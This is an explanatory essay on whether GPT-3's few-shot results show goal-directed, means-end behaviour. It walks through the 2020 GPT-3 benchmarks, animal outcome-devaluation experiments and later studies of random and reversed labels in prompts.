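# GPT-3's few-shot performance as evidence of goal-directed, means-end behaviour in language models

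## GPT-3, few-shot prompting and the meaning of means-end behaviour

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. GPT-3 became well known because it could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. A user wrote a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model often continued the text with the right solution. It translated sentences, answered trivia questions and did simple arithmetic this way.

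When a person solves a task from a few examples, we usually say she takes each step because it gets her closer to the answer. GPT-3's few-shot successes could be explained the same way, as the work of a system that chooses means to an end. Alternatively, GPT-3 may only be continuing a pattern in its prompt, and the right answer happens to be how the pattern continues. This dispute can't be settled while "goal" is vague. Psychologists who study animals define goal-directed behaviour in a way that lets an experiment show that a behaviour is not goal-directed, and their definition applies to language models better than one might expect.

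### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Call the tokens of a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To use invented numbers, if "The" opens a text with probability 0.05, "kettle" follows "The" with probability 0.001, and "boiled" follows "The kettle" with probability 0.2, then "The kettle boiled" has probability 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2, or one in a hundred thousand. The formula holds for any kind of sequence, so it doesn't depend on any assumptions about language. GPT-3 is a language model because it uses one neural network to estimate all the factors.

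During training, the network receives real text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine what it computes) to give the actual next token a higher probability. The algorithm minimises the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large wherever the network gave the actual next token a small probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained this way on 300 billion tokens of text, about four-fifths of it from web pages and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its training objective measures only how well it predicts the next token and does not refer to any task, user or result in the world.

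GPT-3 generates an answer one token at a time. The network takes the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This may take a single round for a one-word answer and a hundred or more for a paragraph.

How Brown and colleagues got answers from GPT-3 also affects what it means to say that the model "chose" one. For free-form answers they used beam search, which keeps several partial continuations (four, in their case) at each step instead of committing to one. The program around the network does this kind of looking ahead, and it searches for probable text, with a correction for length, regardless of what the text might bring about. For multiple-choice questions GPT-3 wrote nothing. The researchers computed the probability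 of each option as a continuation of the question, usually per token so that long options were not penalised for their length. "GPT-3 chose B" means that B came out as the most likely option, which the researchers then counted as the model's answer.

### Demonstrations in the prompt

Here is a short prompt, made up for illustration:

```
Goal: make tea. First step: boil some water.
Goal: post a letter. First step: buy a stamp.
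Goal: get through a locked door. First step:
```

A likely continuation is "find the key". The two finished lines are demonstrations (solved examples of the task), and the last line is the new case.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings that differ in the number of demonstrations in the prompt. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. The one-shot prompt contains a description of the task and one demonstration. The few-shot prompt contains as many demonstrations as fit in GPT-3's context, typically 10 to 100. The context is the amount of text the model can process at once, which is 2,048 tokens or roughly 1,500 English words. The demonstrations were drawn at random from each task's training set where there was one. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where possible the researchers tried several different numbers of demonstrations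 on separate practice data before running the real test.

The weights stay fixed in all three settings. Fine-tuning, the standard method at the time, changes them by training the model further on each new task, and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The demonstrations affect the output only as part of the earlier text, to the right of the bar in the formula above, where they shift the probabilities of what follows. Brown and colleagues named the resulting improvement in-context learning.

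Demonstrations can help a great deal just by showing the format of the answer. In the LAMBADA benchmark, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end after one more word, so a plain language model gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages with a blank at the end, then an arrow, then the missing word. GPT-3 did much better with several such examples in the prompt, but worse with one than with none. They guessed that the models need several examples "to recognize the pattern".

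Describing GPT-3's few-shot performance as "learning" does not settle whether the model has goals. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. That question is separate from whether GPT-3 has goals, because a system could learn an entirely new rule from ten demonstrations and continue it without having any goal.

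### Three models under one name

Later studies report results "for GPT-3" that come from quite different models. OpenAI kept training new versions and offered them through its API, which lets outside programs send prompts to a model. The version from the 2020 paper was called davinci. OpenAI's index of its models, quoted in an answer to Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, puts text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in a separate "GPT-3.5" series with its own base model. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models.

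| Model | How OpenAI trained it | Can anyone still query it? |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (the 2020 GPT-3) | Next-token prediction only: a base model | No, OpenAI shut it down on 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 | Started from code-davinci-002, a base model for text and code; then further training on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that people gave the top rating | No, same date |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002; reinforcement learning towards outputs that a second model, trained on human comparisons, scores highly | No, same date |

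Both of the later models are instruction-tuned, meaning that OpenAI trained them further to follow the instructions in a prompt, but the training methods differed and are easy to confuse. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is largely a correction of this mistake. For months, its author had attributed odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback in conversations with dozens of people, and nobody had objected, although the model had never had that training. A reader's comment on the post relays the account that OpenAI then published, and Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the same difference between the two models.

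This difference matters a lot for the question of means-end behaviour, because only davinci shows what next-token prediction produces by itself. If text-davinci-003 does well on a planning problem, its success may be due to the later training, which pushed the model towards outputs that people approve of.

People outside OpenAI can no longer test the original GPT-3 model, davinci, so the published record has no answers to questions that nobody put to it before January 2024. OpenAI lists the model as "shutdown", meaning that it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI offered davinci-002 as a replacement for its old base models. (Scale AI's older page uses that name for text-davinci-002, a different model.) OpenAI's *davinci-002* says that the replacement was also not trained to follow instructions. But its training text runs to September 2021, while the web pages that made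 up most of GPT-3's came from 2016 to 2019, so the two models are similar but not the same. OpenAI scheduled davinci-002's own shutdown for 28 September 2026.

### What makes an action goal-directed

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, set out the criterion that much of animal-learning research uses. An action is goal-directed if it depends both on the link between the action and its outcome and on the outcome's present value to the animal. If an animal would act the same way even if the action didn't produce the outcome, or even if the animal no longer wanted it, then the outcome does not guide the action, however useful the action may look.

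An experiment with chicks shows why a definition of means-end behaviour has to include the link between the behaviour and its outcome. In *An Approach through the Looking-Glass*, Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in front of a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. Running at the cup drove it away, so the chicks had to walk away from it to bring it closer, but they kept running at it. They plainly wanted the food, and running towards food normally looks like pursuing a goal, but their running did not depend on what it achieved.

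A separate test, called outcome devaluation, checks whether behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. The classic version is in Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats could press a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived from time to time whatever they did. Next, with no lever available, the experimenters let the rats eat one of the two kinds and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats came to reject that kind. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the second kind. The experimenters then returned the lever and counted presses.

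The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellet pressed less than the rats that had developed an aversion to the free one. All the rats had eaten both kinds and had been sick, so general malaise cannot explain the difference.

The most important detail of the final test is that the lever delivered no pellets. If it had, each press would have produced something nasty, and the rats could have learned on the spot to stop pressing, without thinking of the outcome beforehand. Without pellets, they had nothing new to learn from, so they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that this lever gives that pellet and that the pellet is now repulsive.

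Adams followed this up in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). After devaluation, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat, which psychologists call a habit. Before devaluation, both groups were hungry, pressed levers and got fed, so an observer could not have told from their success which rats were goal-directed and which were acting from habit. This is the main reason to be wary of inferring goals from GPT-3's successes.

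*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast, describing habitual behaviour as relatively insensitive to the value of its goal and goal-directed behaviour as selecting actions by their outcomes. But the paper then measures something different, which is how fully a model uses the abilities it has on a task that somebody sets it. A model might score high on that measure and still fail a devaluation test, so using "goal-directed" for both is misleading.

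### Means-ends analysis

The lever press is a single step, but means-end behaviour in the full sense involves a plan with several steps, most of which are worth taking only for what they make possible. There is an old and very explicit account of how a machine could plan this way.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s, and Newell and Simon described it in *GPS, A Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). The program uses a method called means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal and finds a difference between them, then looks up and applies an operator, an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot apply the operator yet, it makes removing the obstacle its new goal and repeats the process.

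Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a father who has to get his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car reduces distance, but his won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop he needs one, so he telephones. He makes the call only as a means to getting his son to school. If the boy wakes up with a fever and stays home, the father has no reason to call unless he needs the car for something else.

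Dickinson and Balleine's test for goal-directed behaviour doesn't specify the mechanism that produces it, so a system could pass without running the procedure Newell and Simon describe. Their General Problem Solver would also pass in a thin sense, because it picks different operators when given a different goal or a changed table of what each operator does. It does this without feelings or consciousness, so the test doesn't require GPT-3 to have either.

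### Two readings of "find the key"

In the locked-door example, the pattern-completion reading is that "find the key" is probable because web text often mentions keys after locked doors, and because the two demonstrations made a short practical instruction the expected form. On the means-end reading, something in GPT-3's computation represents the fact that a key would open the door, and the output depends on that fact and on the goal in the prompt being an open door.

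GPT-3 might answer a question correctly because it selects a step that serves a goal, or because it writes the usual continuation of the text. Ordinary questions cannot distinguish these readings, however many are asked, because the usual continuation is also the useful step. The two readings predict different answers only when a question is designed so that the usual continuation is the wrong step.

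One way is to change what the action does. Suppose the prompt adds that in this building a key jams the lock, a knock opens it and a ring of the bell bolts it. The means-end reading predicts "knock". The pattern-completion reading predicts that the model will tend to answer "find the key", and that this tendency will be stronger the more often the phrase follows locked doors in the training text. The model could still answer "knock" on this reading, because the prompt is also part of the pattern and now contains that word. The prompt should mention the bell as well, because if knocking were the only new action, a model could answer correctly by copying the newly introduced word.

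The devaluation test can be copied more or less directly in a few-shot prompt. The demonstrations repeatedly show a woman pressing the left button of a machine for tea, and the prompt mentions that the right button gives coffee. The prompt then adds that tea now makes her ill and asks which button she presses next. A system that continues the pattern in the demonstrations answers "left". To answer "right", a system has to connect the left button with tea and tea with illness, without having seen a demonstration of the new answer. Omitting that demonstration serves the same purpose as withholding the pellets did in Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

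The prompt is an imperfect copy of the rat experiment. The web contains many stories about people who avoid what made them ill, so the model could switch to "right" by following a familiar pattern. Invented drinks and effects would make that explanation less likely but could not rule it out. The prompt also changes the appetite of a woman in a story rather than that of the subject being tested. A model that passes has kept track of what she wants and what would get it for her, but this does not settle whether the model has a goal of its own.

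A milder test is to change the wording of a problem while keeping the consequences of each action the same, for example by giving the objects nonsense names or phrasing the request in an unusual way. The model's answers should stay mostly as good if they depend on which actions lead to which outcomes, but get worse as the phrasing gets stranger if they depend on familiar wording.

The readings of any such result can overlap. People with goals wrote most of the training text, and the best way to predict the next line of someone's plan may be to compute what would work. A network that did so would be completing a pattern by means-end reasoning. Nor does one failed test show that a model lacks this ability in general. Adams's overtrained rats had acquired a habit of pressing one lever, which is no reason to think that they had lost the ability to act for a goal elsewhere. Similarly, a model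 that writes "left" has failed on that prompt, perhaps because the demonstrations were so repetitive.

The same ambiguity arises outside made-up prompts. Everitt and colleagues asked models to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, and treated the number of measurements as one sign of goal-directedness, since a persistent agent would keep measuring. They conceded that this count cannot distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour, because a language model can get stuck repeating the same action. Telling the two apart would require changing how useful the measurements are and seeing how the model responds. A benchmark that scores answers to fixed questions against a fixed key includes no such change.

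## What the 2020 few-shot tests measured and found

Nearly all the tests in the 2020 GPT-3 paper score answers to fixed questions against a fixed key in this way. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on more than two dozen existing datasets and on some tasks they invented. The invented tasks bear most directly on means-end behaviour, because the researchers designed them to make GPT-3 work something out on the spot or pick up a pattern it had probably not met in training. In his slides *GPT-3 as a few-shot pattern recognizer*, the sceptical computer scientist Yoav Goldberg recalls saying that he would spend $100 million on a huge language model just to show that it doesn't solve language understanding, but he was struck by how well GPT-3 generalised from a few examples.

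### Arithmetic

Each of the ten arithmetic tasks had 2,000 problems with randomly drawn numbers. Nine tasks used a single addition, subtraction or multiplication, phrased as a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and the tenth combined two operations. In the few-shot setting, the prompt included 50 solved problems before each new one. GPT-3 had to write the answer rather than choose from options, and only exact answers counted as correct.

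| Task | Example | No demonstrations | One | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 98 plus 45 | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 556 plus 497 | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 9923 plus 617 | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 24 times 42 | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 6+(4*8) | 9.75% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

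The 80.2% for three-digit addition comes from the paper's text, while its full results table gives 80.4%. In the few-shot tests, GPT-3 did about as well on two-digit subtraction (98.9%) as on two-digit addition, and better on three-digit subtraction (94.2%) than on three-digit addition. With five digits, it got only 9 to 10% of additions and subtractions right. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than a tenth of the other arithmetic problems.

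GPT-3 solved more than three-quarters of the two-digit addition problems without demonstrations, so it must have learned most of that skill in training. The demonstrations may have helped largely by showing what kind of text should follow "A:", since only the bare correct number counted as correct.

To check whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for their three-digit problems, written with symbols ("+" and "=") or words ("plus"). They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Remembering all of these answers would add less than one percentage point to GPT-3's scores. The search would have missed sums laid out in columns or tables. But there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and if the web covered most of them in other layouts, one would expect more than 17 of the test additions to appear in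 the ordinary ones. GPT-3 also did better on subtraction, where the search found fewer matches, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were recalling answers.

Brown and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers and found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1. In 48 plus 76, for instance, forgetting to carry the 1 from 8 plus 6 gives 114 instead of 124. A memorised answer would be unlikely to go wrong in this way, so they took the errors as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the computation. They didn't report how many of the errors were of this kind. A network that predicted each digit mainly from the two digits in the same column would also drop carries, but this would still be a computation of sorts, even if it isn't the method taught in school.

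*Imitating Imitation*, a reply to a sceptical article about GPT-3, also interprets the three-digit scores as evidence of an acquired skill rather than recall. This seems right for short numbers. But a system can compute a sum without having a goal. A pocket calculator computes whatever sum it is given, and would show the same total even if that total were useless or harmful.

### A sum with two steps

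The last task in the table is the smallest multi-step problem in the paper. Each item has three numbers from 0 to 9 and two operations, with brackets around the last two numbers. The researchers drew the numbers at random, and also the operations, from addition, subtraction and multiplication. To solve 6+(4*8), where the asterisk stands for "times", one goes through two steps:

1. 4 × 8 = 32
2. 6 + 32 = 38

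The number 32 is an intermediate result. The only reason to compute it is to use it in the second step, much as the father in Newell and Simon's example telephones the repair shop only to get his son to school.

GPT-3 got 21.3% of these problems right with 50 demonstrations. Addition is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, since GPT-3 made no mistakes on the 2,000 two-digit additions. The paper has no separate test of one-digit multiplication, but times tables are common on the web. If GPT-3 did the two steps in sequence and got each right 95% of the time, it would score about 90%.

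Even 21.3% is weaker evidence of two-step calculation than it looks, because many of the problems are easier than 6+(4*8). Each number has a one in ten chance of being 0, so the share of problems with at least one 0 is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A 0 always removes at least one of the two calculations. For example, 0+(4*8) is the same as 4*8, and 6+(0*8) is 6. More than a quarter of the problems need at most one calculation, apart from the occasional change of sign, and GPT-3's whole score could have come from those. Its score without demonstrations, 9.75%, is close to the 8.9% that a program would get by always answering 0.

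Brown and colleagues concluded from the few-shot score that GPT-3 has "some robustness beyond just single operations". They may be right, but they did not break the score down by type of problem, so the score doesn't establish that GPT-3 solved any problem that needs both steps.

The low score also doesn't show that GPT-3 was unable to combine two steps. The demonstrations went straight from question to answer, so GPT-3 had to write "38" without first writing "32". Later researchers had models write out such steps. This was also the only one of the ten tasks that used symbols and brackets instead of words like "plus", which may have lowered GPT-3's score.

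A perfect score would not have shown means-end behaviour either, because the brackets dictate which operation comes first. In 0*(4*8), for example, someone who would work out 4*8 only to get the final answer will notice the 0 and skip that step, while a program that works through the brackets mechanically will compute 32 and then multiply it by 0. The test cannot distinguish them because it records only the final answer, which is 0 in both cases.

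### Scrambled words

Five further tasks tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to manipulate letters. Brown and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted each one and asked GPT-3 for the original. Each few-shot prompt contained 100 demonstrations.

| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or spaces between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
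| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Scrambled except for the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Scrambled except for the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

These figures come from the paper's table for the word tasks. The paper's main text gives 66.9%, 38.6% and 40.2% for the first three rows, which match a second run with different randomly chosen demonstrations.

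Demonstrations helped much more in the five word-unscrambling tasks than in two-digit addition. All five tasks used the same written instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, which did not specify how the word had been distorted. Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 does seem to learn these tasks from the prompt, because it could rarely do them without demonstrations and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to appear in the training text. They added that they could not be certain of this.

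"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that solving rotated-letter puzzles and anagrams requires "some search", because no fixed rule leads from the scrambled letters back to the word. Search would be relevant to means-end behaviour, since a system that tries candidate words and checks them against the letters is doing something like means-ends analysis. But the researchers inferred the search from the type of puzzle and did not observe it in the network. A practised reader often sees "opponent" in "opoepnnt" at once, without trying other words, and GPT-3 may have done something similar.

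Reversing a word is the easiest of the five rules to explain, but even with a hundred demonstrations GPT-3 reversed only 44 words out of 10,000. A few of those may have been words such as "kayak", which read the same backwards. One likely reason for the failure is that GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so to reverse a word GPT-3 has to know how each token is spelled. The failure is therefore weak evidence for or against goals, because even a system that was trying to reverse the words might have been unable to. It does show that GPT-3 could not learn every simple rule from its prompt.

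### Learning curves without practice

Brown and colleagues plotted in-context learning curves, which show how accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations in the prompt. In their main example, removing inserted symbols, accuracy rose with more demonstrations and with a written instruction. Larger models had steeper curves. With one demonstration, GPT-3 solved 45.4% of the problems, compared with 6.62% for the 13-billion-parameter model. With a hundred demonstrations, the scores were 67.2% and 27.3%.

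GPT-3's accuracy rose because the prompts contained more correct answers. The curves resemble those of an animal improving with practice, but the solved examples came from the researchers' data, not from GPT-3's earlier attempts. Each test problem had its own prompt, and GPT-3 never tried a word, found out that it was wrong and tried another. A rat in Adams's experiments, by contrast, pressed a lever and got a pellet, so its later presses could depend on the results of earlier ones.

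In an experiment on news writing, demonstrations changed the kind of text GPT-3 produced. Given only the opening sentence of a proposed news article, GPT-3 often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and wrote made-up replies to it. The researchers solved this by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt. They wanted an article in both cases, but GPT-3 reliably wrote one only when the prompt made an article the likely continuation, as the pattern-completion reading predicts. However, a human writer given the same sentence and no instructions might also have guessed wrong.

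### Analogies, practical advice and word senses

Brown and colleagues collected 374 analogy questions of the kind that used to appear on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gives a pair of words, and the test-taker picks which of five other pairs has the same relationship. GPT-3 scored 65.2% with 20 demonstrations, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. Random guessing would score 20%, and college applicants averaged 57%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about 53% in all three settings, so only the largest model gained much from the demonstrations.

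One of these questions asks for a pair that matches "lull is to trust", and the right answer is "cajole is to compliance". People lull someone to win her trust and cajole her to get her compliance, so both pairs link an action with its purpose. A model that answers correctly has learned something from text about which actions serve which purposes, but it may still never act for a purpose itself.

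Of the datasets in the paper, PIQA comes closest to testing the choice of means to an end. Each question gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of achieving it. For example, to apply sealant to wood, one should take a brush and either "brush on" or "drip on" the sealant until the wood is saturated. GPT-3 got 82.8% right with demonstrations and 81.0% without. Both scores beat the previous record of 79.4%, held by a model that had additional training on the task.

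A correct answer to the sealant question doesn't show that GPT-3 worked out what dripping would do to the wood. Brown and colleagues scored PIQA by comparing the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option, and "brush on" is both the better method and the more usual phrase after "using a brush", so either could explain the choice. They also remark that GPT-3 seemed to have trouble with everyday physics despite its PIQA score, for instance with whether cheese melts in the fridge. This is an informal impression, without numbers, but it's a reason not to take the PIQA score as proof that GPT-3 could work out what an action would do.

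Some of the PIQA material might also have been in GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from that text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore flagged every test item that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with the training text, and recalculated each score without the flagged items. Most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, they flagged 29% of the items, and the score dropped by three percentage points without them. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop, so they suspected that the flagged questions were just easier. They could not prove this and marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

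GPT-3's clearest few-shot failure on an existing dataset was on WiC (Word-in-Context), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test set, no better than chance. (The paper also reports a score of 51.4% on a separate set of practice questions.) The researchers tried several other phrasings of the task, but none worked well. BERT-Large, a much smaller model that had additional training on the task, scored 69.6%.

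With the same number of demonstrations, GPT-3 got 92% on COPA, a test with questions such as whether someone's body cast a shadow "because the sun was rising" or because the grass was cut. The right answer in COPA is a natural way to continue the sentence, whereas in WiC it is a judgement about two complete sentences, and neither "yes" nor "no" would naturally follow them in ordinary usage. But GPT-3 also got 76.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, so it did not succeed only where the answer was a natural continuation.

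Brown and colleagues suggest another explanation for the WiC score. GPT-3 reads only from left to right, which may make it hard to go back and compare two pieces of text. If so, the score reflects a missing skill, and a system that had a goal but lacked this skill would also have failed.

### What the tests left out

In these tests, GPT-3 could not act on anything and got no feedback. The researchers compared each answer with a key and moved on to the next problem, which was the same whether the last answer was right or wrong. Some tests offered a choice between options, but each option was a final answer and did not lead to a further step.

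By Dickinson and Balleine's criterion, behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on what it brings about and on whether that result is wanted. Brown and colleagues varied the model's size, the number of demonstrations and sometimes the wording of the prompt. These changes affect the model's capability and how clearly the prompt indicates the task, but not what an answer leads to or whether anybody wants it. They could have written a prompt in which giving the correct answer to an addition problem sets off an alarm that everyone in the story wants to avoid, and checked whether GPT-3 still gave that answer. They had no reason to, because they were studying how well a model can do new tasks without further training.

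### The authors' caveats

Brown and colleagues return to a question their footnote left open, whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the demonstrations (task learning) or only recognises one from training (task recognition). They describe these as two ends of a spectrum and suspect that GPT-3's place on it varies by task. They write that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training, though possibly from text that looked very different from the test material. They think it more likely that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words and use invented words from the prompt.

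One test gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going out for ice cream. The sentence is a little odd, but GPT-3 had clearly picked up the verb from the prompt, and it gave the verb a past tense. However, the researchers tried only a handful of such words and judged the results by eye. They also note that it is unclear what people learn from scratch and what they take from earlier examples.

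The paper mentions goal-directed action only once, in its discussion of GPT-3's limitations. It notes that GPT-3's training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance, and that users have to turn whatever they want done into a prediction problem. It suggests that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just ...". The paper doesn't define "goal-directed", and the remark is about what such systems should ultimately be like, so it doesn't support the idea that GPT-3 already had goals. The ways forward it lists include learning an objective from people and further training with reinforcement learning, two methods that OpenAI later combined in text-davinci-003.

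## How examples in a prompt produce the answer

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises one it already knows. Correct demonstrations cannot settle this, because either process would lead to the right answer. Other researchers therefore shuffled the demonstrations, or randomised or reversed their answers, and checked how the model's answers changed.

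### The order of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested how much GPT-3's accuracy depends on features of the prompt that should not matter. One of their tasks was SST-2, in which a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four solved examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. For the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With one pair of examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

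GPT-3 tends to repeat labels, the answers attached to the demonstrations in its prompt. It was more likely to give labels that appeared often in the prompt, and especially those near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On factual questions, such as where somebody was born, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. GPT-3 was also more likely to answer with words that are common in ordinary text. On a balanced set of encyclopedia topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

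Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the new case with "N/A", which gives the model nothing to classify. After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% instead of 50%. They divided each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". If a real review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative".

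The full-size GPT-3 was steadier on film reviews, but its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic still varied with the choice of demonstrations. With four demonstrations, it averaged 61.0%, and the standard deviation between different sets was 10.9 points. Calibration raised the average to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

The correction uses no labelled data and adds no information about news, so GPT-3's probabilities must already have contained most of the information needed to sort the articles. The bias is pattern completion, since a label's position in the prompt has nothing to do with whether it is right for the next review. But GPT-3 also had real skill at the task, and the order experiments don't show whether that skill came from training or from the prompt.

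### Random labels

If GPT-3 learns a task from its demonstrations, wrong demonstrations should ruin its performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this with six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The models included the original base GPT-3, which they ran on only six of the datasets because of limited resources. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another the researchers drew each label at random from the possible answers.

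Using random labels instead of correct ones in the demonstrations lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Prompts with random labels still generally did better than prompts without demonstrations.

This result is a bit less surprising than it seems, because a random label in a two-way task is right half the time, so a prompt with 16 demonstrations still has about eight correct ones. Min and colleagues therefore also tried labels that were always wrong. With these labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still scored higher than it did without demonstrations.

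Other changes did more damage. When the researchers replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to predict a label from a text lost 5 to 16 points. Leaving out the labels or the texts was about as bad as having no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations seem to have helped mostly by showing what kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the format. The models had presumably learned in training that "superb" goes with "positive". Using demonstrations to identify a task already learned is called task recognition.

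Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they do if it includes adapting to the format and the set of answers. However, all these tasks come from established benchmarks in ordinary language, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels. Brown and colleagues' letter puzzles are synthetic. There are also large exceptions to the averages, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on the sentiment of financial news.

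### Reversed and meaningless labels

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, created a sharper conflict between prompt and training. They used six two-way tasks with 32 demonstrations per prompt and reversed a growing share of the labels, until every favourable review was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". They still scored answers by the true labels, so a model that ignores the reversal should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows it should fall well below 50%.

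When all the labels on the examples in the prompt were reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the new rule. The accuracy of the base GPT-3 models, including davinci, fell only to about the level of guessing. The reversed labels stopped davinci from applying the usual rule but didn't get it to apply the opposite one.

This result fits with the random-label experiment, because random labels support the usual rule about as often as they contradict it, whereas all 32 reversed labels contradict it. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that the open LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels on tasks they could do with normal ones. So models do use the labels, even if a few wrong ones have little effect.

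Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to follow reversed labels to size. That is hard to judge from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and had trained it differently. The paper counts davinci, with 175 billion parameters, as a "small" model because it behaved like one. Google's PaLM models are a better comparison because they differ only in size. Their accuracy with reversed labels fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance, so further training can also make a model keep using a label's usual meaning.

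In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

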